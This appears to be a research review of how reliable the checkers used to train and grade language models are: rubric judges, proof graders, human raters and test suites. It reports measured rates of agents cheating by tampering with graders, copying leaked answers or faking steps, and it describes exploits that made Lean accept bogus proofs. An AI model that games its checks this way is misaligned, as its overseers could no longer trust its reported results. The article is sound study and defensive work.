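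These results should be generalized with caution. The extra tests are an imperfect stand-in for V*. In an audit of all 2,821 accepted programs that failed them, only about 48% were definitely wrong, and many of the others failed because the extra tests were faulty. Two more model families gave similar results, and runs of 800 steps showed no growth in false positives, though for one family the experiment could easily have missed a modest rise. All the models had 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones may be better at discovering a trick that works across tasks.

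In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model proposes counterexamples to mathematical statements, and a separate program for each statement checks them. One of its authors examined 101 accepted and 76 rejected outputs and found two wrong verdicts in each group, with no sign of reward hacking. Given the sample size, the true share of accepted outputs that are wrong could still be about 7%. V is probably very close to V* here because a program can test everything that matters about a counterexample.

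### Rubrics and the judges that apply them

A checker of final answers does not assess the reasoning that produced them. In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Yuan, Mang and colleagues (2025) found that models often reach right answers through unsound steps, and proposed rewarding the reasoning according to a rubric. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, and a language model decides which of them an output meets. Developers also use rubrics to train models on medical and scientific questions that have no answer key.

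In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on such questions, using GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of three stronger models gave reference verdicts but never supplied the reward.

Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. It wrongly credited 10% of all medical criteria and 20% of all scientific ones. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields and wrongly credited about 5%.

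Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share of criteria newly credited by the judge that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed at 15–21% and 19–28% respectively, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving to the end.

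So accuracy before training identified the better judge. Gupta and Joshi cite a benchmark study with a similar pattern, in which judges with 81% accuracy or less made models worse, while judges with 92% or more improved them. But a developer who knew only that the weak judge wrongly credited one medical criterion in ten would probably not have guessed that most of its new credits would eventually be wrong. The two figures cover different sets of criteria, and criteria whose verdict has just changed are more likely to be close calls. That may explain why the share of new credits that were wrong started as high as 39%, but not why it rose to 65%.

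The weak judge gave credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part, for a claim the answer only implied, or for a related point instead of the required one. These mistakes weren't new exploits like the gibberish in the mathematics runs. Their mix barely changed during training, and the strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes about one-seventh as often.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't need a panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probabilities it gave those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two narrowed while the panel's scores improved and stopped narrowing around when those scores peaked. The weak judge's own scores couldn't be used to detect that peak, since they rose until the end or nearly so.

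Even a perfect judge would only check answers against the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the three-model panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it applied the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts when it compared them without a rubric. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.1 points but lowered conciseness by 2.9, factual correctness by 0.9 and overall quality by 1.0.

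The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 9% penalized errors or unwanted material. The facts a good medical answer should mention are much easier to list than all the ways an answer could mislead. Training therefore produced longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. A better judge narrows the gap between the judge and the rubric, but not the gap between the rubric and V*. Judge quality still mattered, since overall quality fell less with the strong judge than with the weak one.

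These results depend on the panel's reliability, and the panel may share some weaknesses with the judges. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which models trained against reasoning judges learned to write outputs that also fooled the stronger judge the researchers used as a reference. Another limitation is that Mahmoud and colleagues trained only once in each configuration.

### Graders of written proofs

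V* is clearer for a proof in ordinary prose than for medical advice, because experts mostly agree on whether a proof is valid. But no program can check such a proof directly, so developers again use language models as judges. MiniMax's *MaxProof*, a technical post about the company's M2 and M3 language models, describes how this approach went wrong in one generation and what the company changed for the next.

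For M2, a single judge scored each proof against a rubric, and the scores kept rising. MiniMax later compared them with an independent scorer's. The share of proofs that the training judge scored highly and the independent scorer rated poorly had grown from 2.9% to 8.0%. The proofs had also grown from about 3,500 characters to 10,000. Most had come to use the same set of headings, and the share with one stock opening had risen from 10% to 90%. At the hardest steps, the model often wrote only that the result followed.

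MiniMax describes this as a slow drift towards whatever the judge scored highly, which a test on a fixed set of proofs can't fully reveal. For M3, the company put a low false positive rate ahead of average accuracy, even if the judge then rejected more correct proofs. Simple rules first give a score of zero to malformed or overlong outputs. A language model then rewrites each remaining proof in a standard format, so that style can't raise the score. Three differently configured judges score the rewritten proof, and it receives the lowest of the three scores.

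Requiring several judges to agree can reduce false positives while lowering accuracy. Suppose that half of the proofs are correct, and that each of three judges accepts 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones. One judge alone is right 90% of the time. If all three must accept and their errors are independent, they pass 73% of correct proofs and 0.1% of wrong ones. Accuracy falls to 86%, but the ratio of the two acceptance rates rises from 9 to 729. Combining real judges helps much less because their errors overlap. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

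A companion paper of the same name, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports that M3 scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 36 out of 42 on the 2026 US olympiad, above the gold-medal threshold in both. These scores also depend on a search through many candidate proofs, so they don't show how much the stricter grading contributed.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), about the Nemotron models, shows more clearly how strictness affects a checker's errors, though in a search rather than in training. Its checker collects 16 judgments on each proof, eight from each of two models, and accepts the proof only if all 16 are favourable. The rule is this strict because accepting a wrong proof ends the search, while rejecting a correct one only delays it. Lowering the requirement to 14 raised the share of wrong proofs accepted from about 1% to 17%. It also recovered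 some correct proofs, but no more than the number of wrong ones it added. The choice of models mattered too. One of the two models alone accepted 4.5% of wrong proofs. Adding eight judgments from the other strict model cut this to 1.1%, while adding eight from a more lenient model cut it only to 3.4%.

### Human raters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the older method of training language models, using a reward model that predicts human preferences. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied how this training affects people's own judgment. They had 35 people judge answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes for each, and 10 student programmers judge programs, with ten minutes for each. The outputs came from models before and after RLHF.

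Training hardly changed how often the outputs were correct, but people approved more of them. With a reward model built for the question-answering task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. With a general-purpose reward model, it rose from 47% to 70%. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models gave more correct outputs and misled people far less often.

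None of these raters had taken part in the training. The models had learned to satisfy an automatic substitute for them (for programs, the two easiest tests of each task), and what they learned also misled people. Their wrong answers came with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read and passed the few tests that raters wrote themselves.

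For a while this was the best direct evidence that feedback training makes models better at misleading people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, then found major bugs in the code, which they believe made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy to hack. They corrected the one setting they studied and couldn't reproduce the effect. They don't dispute that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The original figures may still be accurate about how people responded to those outputs, but they are no longer good evidence that ordinary feedback training produces such outputs.

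In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), models earned their reward only by changing a listener's belief. When the listeners were stubborn, fabricated claims on the Old Bailey test set rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. These models also used false information more than models trained on neutral listeners, so a sceptical listener provided no protection. This is an extreme case, because the reward didn't depend on the truth at all. A rater who tries to judge correctness will catch some falsehoods, and training then penalizes those.

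In Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), people chose between two texts, and the experimenter then secretly swapped their choice for the other text. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps, which suggests that many of the preferences were weakly held. Wu also found that corrupting between a sixth and a third of the preference labels used to train reward models halved the reward signal but barely changed the models' accuracy at picking the preferred text of a pair. Pairwise accuracy depends only on which text scores higher, so it can stay the same when the gap between the scores shrinks.

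It is less clear how much harm this does. Choosing the highest-scoring of several outputs also depends only on how they are ranked, so it can still work when the signal is weaker. Wu showed that this selection became no better than chance when half of the labels were corrupt, even though the winning scores still rose with the number of candidates. But if corrupting a label means swapping it, labels that are half corrupt contain no information, so selection would be expected to do no better than chance.

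### Error rates and exploitability

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that a checker's error rate matters less than whether the producer can find and reproduce its errors. They cite a run against a language-model judge in which 94% of outputs became the same empty opening phrase. With another judge, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into blank outputs. But a Qwen model still reached 72% on MATH-500 when the rewards for a random 40% of questions were reversed, compared with 76% with error-free rewards.

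In several cases in the survey, a checker's test results were a poor guide to how well it worked in training. The discriminative checker xVerify is far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker, but using it as the reward improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. A model that scores individual reasoning steps withstood one kind of deliberate attack but then failed in training. A judge with a checklist trained better models than specialized reward models that had scored higher on a standard accuracy test.

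The claim about exploitability is of limited use to developers because it is partly true by definition. Gupta and Joshi define exploitable errors as the ones that training can reinforce, so it is unsurprising that these do the most damage. The claim becomes useful only if someone can tell beforehand which errors are exploitable. The off-the-shelf mathematics checker shows that this is hard. Simple attacks fooled it easily, but the model in training never used them.

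Error rates also matter more than the slogan suggests. A Llama model collapsed when 30% of its rewards were randomly reversed, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicted only slower learning. Some systematic errors do harm even though the producer can't exploit them. Replacing 10% of the answer keys with a model's own typical mistakes lowered its average accuracy by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8 points.

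Gupta and Joshi acknowledge that the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and few of the trained models had more than 32 billion parameters. Most tasks were mathematical, and several central results came from a single run or a single pair of model and judge. The reliance on Qwen is a particular problem because random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. With random rewards, other model families gained little or got worse. One proposed explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen many of the test problems.

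The survey also treats it as an open hypothesis that checkers with a trusted key or test suite get less reliable as the producer improves. The leaky-tests experiment measured this for small models and found no change. Gupta and Joshi note that no theoretical analysis of exploitable errors yet covers GRPO. Moya and colleagues' analysis is close, but it covers a simpler training rule that doesn't compare outputs within a group.

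The largest gap concerns agents, which are models that use tools to work through long tasks, such as repairing a software repository. Gupta and Joshi found no controlled training studies of checkers for such work. Researchers know about these checkers only through audits, in which someone searches for wrong outputs that pass.

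## Searching for wrong programs that pass the tests

Most checkers for software agents are sets of tests, so an auditor can probe them by writing wrong programs and seeing whether any pass. Each one that passes is a false positive, found without a training run, though this kind of search can't prove that a checker is sound.

### What a finite set of tests leaves open

No finite set of tests rules out every wrong program. If someone adds a line to a correct sorting function that makes it return an empty list for one particular input list, the function is now wrong but still passes unless the tests include that list. There are 2^320 lists of ten 32-bit numbers, so the programming instructor can't try them all. Going from twenty tests to twenty thousand would catch many more accidental mistakes, but the soundness error over all producers would still be 1.

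Programmers often judge a set of tests by its coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during testing. Coverage is a poor guide here because a lookup table of the tests' expected answers can have full coverage. Mutation testing is closer to a search for wrong programs that pass. A tool makes small changes to a correct program, such as deleting a line, and counts how many of the altered programs the tests reject. But it only samples wrong programs that resemble the correct one.

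The instructor can bound the chance that a bad function passes by testing each submission on new random lists drawn after the student hands it in. A function that is wrong on at least 1% of such lists passes 500 of them with probability at most 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, no matter who wrote it. However, this bound is for a weaker criterion than correctness, namely being right on more than 99% of random lists. The function that fails on one particular list still passes almost every time.

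In 2023, researchers expanded the tests in the HumanEval benchmark 80-fold. According to Gupta and Joshi, this lowered models' scores by up to 19.3–28.9% and showed that 11% of the benchmark's own reference solutions were wrong. Nobody had written the failing programs to exploit the original tests, so the expansion measured how often unintentional errors passed them. An attacker would probably get wrong programs past those tests more often.

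### An attacker that writes wrong patches

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks for coding agents, each based on a real bug report from an open-source Python project. The agent writes a patch, and the benchmark runs the project's tests on it, including tests that failed until the project's developers fixed the bug. According to *RoboBugBench* (2026), 93 annotators reviewed 1,699 candidate tasks for the benchmark and flagged 61.1% for unfair tests. But they only looked for tests that reject valid patches, so they did not estimate how many wrong patches pass.

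*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) searched for wrong patches on 49 of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote patches meant to pass the existing tests while changing the program's behavior, and the benchmark's own software ran them. Two further rounds used the logs of failed patches to guide new ones. The first version of the audit counted 14 tasks as hackable (28.5%). For nine of them (18.4% of the sample), a patch had passed in the first round. The model calls for the whole search cost about six dollars.

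Gupta and Joshi's survey cites the 28.5% figure, which Rajan has since corrected. On three of the 14 tasks, the only patches that passed contained the developers' own fix, so the model had produced a correct patch when asked for a wrong one. Excluding these three leaves 11 in 49, or 22.4%. A patch that behaves differently from the developers' fix may also be valid, so stricter definitions of a wrong patch lower the rate further. The rate is 16.3% counting only patches that a human reader labelled as hacks, and 8.2% counting only patches that go wrong on inputs described in the bug report.

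The soundness error on each hackable task is 1, so these percentages aren't soundness errors. A better attacker might still succeed on the other tasks. On the same tests, the rate rose to 32.0% with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the attacker, and to 57.8% when the attacker could also see 30 lines of the developers' fix (which a model in training could not). *RoboBugBench* cites another audit in which 77% of SWE-bench Verified tasks accepted at least one wrong patch.

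Developers use similar collections of tasks to supply rewards in training. Rajan sampled 20 tasks from one of them, R2E-Gym, and got usable results on 16. With one attempt per task, the tests for four of the 16 (25.0%) accepted a patch that was meant to be wrong. Rajan hadn't stored the patches, so labeling them as wrong relies on the attacker's description of its strategy, and the corrected count is two to four. In the training data of SWE-smith, another such collection, Rajan has confirmed 324 wrong fixes.

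The first version also reported that models exploit these weaknesses in practice. Across 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, success rates were about 14 percentage points higher on hackable tasks than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Rajan later found that this gap was indistinguishable from the gap that randomly chosen tasks would give. The audit is good evidence that wrong patches can pass, but it doesn't show how often models submit them.

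### Stronger tests have errors too

The obvious repair is to add tests that the wrong patches fail. Rajan had a language model write such tests and used a language-model judge to decide whether each would reject the wrong patch it targeted. According to the judge's verdicts, this repaired 10 of 11 tasks. But when Rajan ran eight of the approved tests, one worked, one couldn't run, and the developers' own fix failed the other six. One of these six required a function that encodes special characters to decode them.

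Rajan then ran every new test on the developers' fix before the judge saw it. The fix failed 65 of 105 tests (61.9%), so adding those 65 tests would have made the benchmark reject correct patches. With this filter and some retries, the procedure seemed to repair 9 of 11 tasks, but running the tests against the wrong patches later confirmed only one of seven claimed repairs, so the judge's approval could not replace running the tests. Faults in Rajan's software affected these runs, and a better setup might get better results.

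In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests for about half of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Their system adds tests for code that the existing tests miss, then writes plausible wrong patches and more tests to catch them. The new tests rejected about 20% of the previously passing patches from the 30 best agents, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) adds that on 53 of the 500 tasks, Yu and colleagues first had to revise or remove new tests that required behaviour specific to the developers' patch. They classified only 100 of the 2,184 rejected patches by hand, so the 20% figure depends mostly on the revised tests being right.

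For each patch that passed the tests, an automated auditor in *SWE-Proof* (2026) tried to write a new test that the patch would fail and the developers' fix would pass. It found such a test for 26.8% of the patches. The auditor searches for inputs that a patch handles incorrectly, whereas a formal proof can show that none exist. Like the tests of Yu and colleagues, it treats the developers' fix as V*, even where the bug report allows other solutions.

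### Newer benchmarks

Rajan's latest version covers four benchmarks released in 2026. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attacked each task first without seeing the tests and then with access to them, usually making one attempt under each condition. An attack counted as a success only if its output passed the task's tests but failed an extra test or a corrected grader that the reference solution passed.

| Benchmark | Tasks attacked | Tasks that accepted a wrong output |
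|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | 100 | 23 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 112 | 9 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 62 | 2 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 67 | 1 |

SWE-bench Pro V2 had the highest rate even though its developers had spent 404 hours repairing it. One patch it accepted was a lookup table of the tested cases, like the one in the sorting example. On another 35 of its tasks, Rajan couldn't tell whether a patch that passed was right or wrong. The three successes on the Terminal-Bench sets all came from an attacker that had read the checker.

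A failed attack is weak evidence that a grader is sound, as results on Terminal-Bench-Science show. This benchmark grades scientific outputs such as fitted parameters. Rajan gave an agent up to an hour per task to work out how the grader probably operated and try at least three kinds of attack, without reading the tests. It succeeded on none of the 61 tasks it finished. Rajan then took the reference outputs for 40 tasks and corrupted them in known ways, such as rescaling them or adding noise. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs. The agent had finished four of those five tasks without finding an attack that worked.

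Attacks show that wrong programs can pass a task's tests, but the models on a leaderboard may not submit such programs. Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches by five of the highest-scoring models on DeepSWE 1.1 and confirmed 12 as wrong (0.9%). This is a lower bound, because a patch counted only if it behaved differently on a stated requirement and three separate model reviews found it wrong. Another project, TestJack, refuted 43.5% of passing DeepSWE runs, but it used other models and a different rule. These estimates are too far apart to establish what share of passing patches is wrong.

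### How often models cheat unasked

An agent that can read and write files can cheat in ways other than submitting a wrong program, such as finding the answers or changing the code that grades it. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) identified eight recurring flaws that allow such cheating in agent benchmarks. Rajan counts 45 confirmed exploits from their project, across eight major benchmarks, that relied on poor separation between the agent and the grader.

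Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, measured how often 13 models cheat when an honest solution is available and nobody has suggested cheating. The tasks involve several steps, such as cleaning data, training a small model on it and reporting the results. Thaman recorded every command and sorted exploits into six types:

- using leaked answers or metadata
- tampering with the evaluation
- skipping or faking required steps
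- exploiting weak checks of the output's format
- tailoring the work to the visible checks
- disrupting the grading

A run could count as both correct and exploitative. For example, an agent that copies leaked answers gets the right result. Accepting that run is a false positive only if V* covers the method as well as the result.

On the standard tasks, exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Thaman also made harder versions, with larger inputs and tighter limits but the same opportunities to cheat. On these, the typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, to 1.8% and 1.2% for the two Claude models and 22.3% for R1-Zero. The increases for the Claude models are too small to be conclusive individually, but the overall pattern is clear.

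DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero but relies less on reinforcement learning, cheated in only 0.6% of runs. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning encourages cheating, although the two models' later training differed in other ways.

Thaman then hardened the environment by restricting file access, protecting the grading code, checking intermediate steps and randomizing some intermediate outputs. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success hardly changed, going from 83.2% to 82.8%. So most of the runs that had cheated could have succeeded without cheating. These protections are not technically difficult, but many public benchmarks lack them.

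EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt to produce such behaviour through training on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type had its own flawed checker, and a secure checker measured the true result. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters were very slow to learn to exploit the flawed checkers, if they learned at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the two checkers' rewards grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself. Part of that gap came from genuine attempts with bugs that passed weak tests, much as in the leaky-tests experiment.

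The model family seems to matter. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, a Qwen model and a GPT-OSS model each found about 35%. Without that instruction, the GPT-OSS model still cheated in about 25% of cases, but the Qwen model did so in fewer than 5%. The slow learning in EleutherAI's runs may therefore reflect the use of Qwen models more than reinforcement learning in general.

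Cybersecurity tests have produced higher rates in more recent models. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that all five models it had tested tried to cheat. Most would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026) in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs per model (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). Cheating meant going beyond the task or breaking its rules, for example by searching the web for a published solution.

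In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) found more cheating on another set of 23 cybersecurity tasks. Across 22 models, 37.1% of passes involved cheating. The models passed 41.5% of tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating.

Detecting cheating may not require more tests. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that a language-model judge was very good at detecting unambiguous cheating on programming problems, and that hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

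### The December 2026 measurements

News stories in early December 2026 reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than their rivals. The results come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on 20 models by the AI security company Gray Swan. The cheating rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The figures below for the GPT and Gemini 4 models come from Gray Swan's own pages, and the others come from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

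| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences mean little, but sampling error can't explain the gap between the top and the bottom of the table. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that they stay out of training data. Its definition of cheating is broader than fooling a checker. For example, one agent counted as cheating because, to free up storage, it deleted a file that another team was using. The rates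 therefore aren't comparable with Thaman's or with those from the cybersecurity tests.

### Inclination and soundness

These rates describe the models that produce the outputs. A model that is less inclined to cheat gives a checker better outputs to judge, but the checker would still accept the same wrong outputs if it received them.

Suppose one producer cheats in 0.8% of its runs and another in 62.8%, and every cheat passes the tests. Both producers' honest attempts are right 80% of the time, and the tests accept all correct programs and 5% of honest mistakes. About 2% of the first producer's accepted outputs are wrong, compared with 68% of the second's. The first producer is clearly the better choice, but the tests have a soundness error of 1 in both cases because every cheat passes.

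Selection can also undo the advantage of a low cheating rate. Suppose the first producer solves a very hard task honestly in only 0.1% of tries and still cheats in 0.8%. If it resamples until something passes, the result is a cheat about 89% of the time, even if no honest mistakes pass. Training on the tests' verdicts would reinforce those cheats. Thaman's results on harder tasks suggest that the cheating rate also rises when honest work gets more difficult.

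An agent's inclination to cheat also depends on circumstances unrelated to the checker. Kouremetis found that instructions not to cheat lowered the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But under the strictest instructions, eight models still passed by cheating, and four models cheated more than before. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before seeing any teammate's work, 33% cheated. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. A low cheating rate measured on single agents may therefore not hold for the same agents in a team.

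How often models exploit a checker also depends on what the user asks for. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in only 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, but Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same generation, found wrong patches that passed the tests on 23 of 100 SWE-bench Pro V2 tasks when Rajan asked it to. If a checker is safe only because the models it usually checks don't try to fool it, it doesn't protect against a user who asks them to.

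Unlike training or instructions, hardening changes the checker and its surroundings. An agent that can't reach the answers can't copy them, even if it is inclined to cheat. But Thaman tested the hardened environment with the same 13 models and didn't ask them to attack it. Those models still cheated 0.8% of the time, and a determined attacker might succeed much more often.

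## Formal proof checkers under adversarial use

A mathematical proof can cover every input to a program, whereas tests only sample its behaviour. A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, where every statement has an exact meaning. If it works as designed, it accepts no proof of a false statement, however clever the producer is and however long it searches. For this reason, people usually rank proof assistants as the most trustworthy checkers. AI developers mostly use one called Lean, both to check their models' mathematics and to supply rewards in training. In 2026, researchers and AI systems found several ways to make Lean accept bogus proofs.

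### How Lean checks a proof

Lean treats a statement as a type, meaning a description of a kind of object, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. For example, a proof of "if n is even, then n² is even" is a function that turns any proof that n is even into a proof that n² is even. If someone gives this function a proof that n is odd, the types don't match and Lean rejects the step.

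A component called the kernel does this checking. It works out the type of each expression, decides whether two expressions are equal by definition, and checks definitions of new kinds of data. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that a small, separate kernel makes the system easier to trust.

Most people write proofs using tactics, which are programs that search for a proof of the current goal, rather than in the kernel's own language. A system much larger than the kernel translates the result for it. That system also reads files, stores finished proofs and reports whether a proof succeeded. A faulty tactic can't make a false theorem pass as long as the kernel checks what the tactic produced.

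Lean lets any file add new notation and tactics, and it runs the file's code while reading it. Checking a stranger's proof in the ordinary way therefore means running the stranger's code. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug? A wager* (2026), that code can change what the word "theorem" does in the rest of the file, or tamper with the copy of Lean on the user's disk.

An accepted proof establishes what its reader thinks it does only if four conditions hold. The kernel must be sound. The surrounding software must pass it the right proof and report the kernel's verdict correctly. The proof must not depend on axioms (unproved assumptions) beyond the standard ones. And the formal statement must express what its author meant. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, recommends stricter checks for malicious proofs, which are designed to mislead,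 than for honest ones, which may contain mistakes but are not meant to mislead. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

### The software around the kernel

The easiest attacks exploit the software that reports the kernel's verdict. In *Potential tactic bug*, Gittis (2025) described a model that scored 99.83% on miniF2F, a set of competition problems. Every proof used the same faulty tactic. After it ran, Lean showed no remaining goals at the end of the proof, so the model got credit. The kernel had rejected the proofs, but the error message appeared next to the theorem's name. This trick worked on almost every problem, whereas a mistake that passed on one task in the leaky-tests experiment rarely helped with the next.

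In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a tactic that searches for useful theorems could fail and leave a placeholder where the proof should be, without the usual warning. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that at least three published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, relied on this fault. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) examines a proof of this kind that looks like an ordinary induction. Listing the axioms it used exposed the placeholder.

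One defence is to recheck the finished proof with the kernel, without running the tactics, but not every checking service does this. *AXLE* (2026) describes a cloud service whose proof check accepts a contradiction if the file adds it with the kernel's check switched off. Its developers say this never happens among the cooperative users they built the service for, and they advise anyone checking hostile proofs to add a stricter tool. The service can therefore be very accurate on average for its users and still have a soundness error of 1 over all producers.

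Running the proof through the kernel again may not be enough either. *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, January 2026) presents a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, only a few lines long, that passed lean4checker and SafeVerify, two tools designed to catch such tricks. Lean4checker replays stored proofs through the kernel, and SafeVerify also compares the theorem with a trusted copy of the statement.

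Hanson's file used low-level code to build a malformed object that Lean treated as a whole number. Lean's kernel has fast built-in arithmetic for whole numbers, which does not check that they are well formed. By that arithmetic, the object was neither greater than a certain large number nor less than or equal to it. This is a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved.

Comparator, a newer checker from the organization that develops Lean, rejected the proof. The two older tools load Lean's compiled files directly into memory, and those files can contain the damaged object intact. Comparator instead exports the proof as text and then reads the text back in. The export wrote the damaged object as the ordinary number 4,294,967,296, and the contradictory comparisons fail for that number.

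SafeVerify's developer published a fix five and a half hours after Hanson's post. The tool was supposed to ban the unsafe code Hanson used, but it searched for such code only after a step that omitted it. Henrik Böving, who works on Comparator, replied that attackers could probably build many other damaged objects, and that the only consistent defence was not to load compiled files from untrusted people. He described everyday Lean as a fast version built on the assumption that its user means well.

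Comparator requires someone trustworthy to write the statement to be proved in a separate "challenge" file. It builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, which limits what the producer's code can access, and exports the result as text. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the submission proves exactly the statement in the challenge file, that every definition the statement depends on is unchanged, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. It then runs the whole proof through the kernel.

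*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of open mathematical problems, accepts only proofs that pass Comparator. The model works in one isolated container and Comparator runs in another, both without network access. This setup still relies on the kernel, the sandbox and Comparator itself, and on correct use. Comparator's instructions, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, warn users not to compile the submission before running Comparator, because the submission's code could alter the challenge file.

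### Axioms and compiled code

A proof can follow every rule and still depend on an unproved assumption. Lean has three standard axioms, which its developers consider harmless, and any file can declare more. A producer that declares "2 + 2 = 5" as an axiom can then prove it as a theorem in one step. The kernel is right to accept this proof, because the theorem follows from the axiom.

Lean has a command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on, so a checker can run it and reject any proof that uses axioms beyond the standard three. Rute (2025) argued that a checker for hostile proofs shouldn't rely on this command, because it is user-interface code that may have bugs. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) describes a simpler problem. Its system read the list of axioms from the log that Lean prints while building a file, but a file can print anything to that log, including a fake list. The system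 accepted a proof of a contradiction. The fix was to replace the log with a separate program that traces the axioms directly, and to add a test that plants a false axiom and requires the program to reject it.

Some proofs also depend on compiled code. Lean can settle a claim by compiling a calculation and running it, which is often much faster than evaluating it in the kernel. The result enters the proof as an extra axiom, so the proof can be trusted only if the compiler is correct and every piece of fast code that replaces a logical definition matches that definition.

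In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits used a mismatch of this kind to produce another tiny "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* traces the fault to a function that extracts part of a text string. When the starting position is an enormous number, far beyond the end of the string, the logical definition gives an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. Combining the two results proves that an empty string equals a non-empty one.

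Trail of Bits found the fault while using GPT-5.6 for code review, and stresses that it was not a kernel bug. The list of axioms included the extra axiom, so anyone who allowed only the three standard ones would have rejected the proof. Lean's developers merged a fix for the underlying memory problem about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining mismatch within five days. All stable versions up to 4.33.1 have the fault, and the fix first appeared in a test release of 4.34.0.

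### Bugs in the kernel

A bug in the kernel itself is more serious, because careful export and a strict rule on axioms may not stop a producer from exploiting it. A producer that uses such a bug to prove one contradiction can then prove any statement, whereas a wrong patch that passes the tests for one SWE-bench task is useless on the others.

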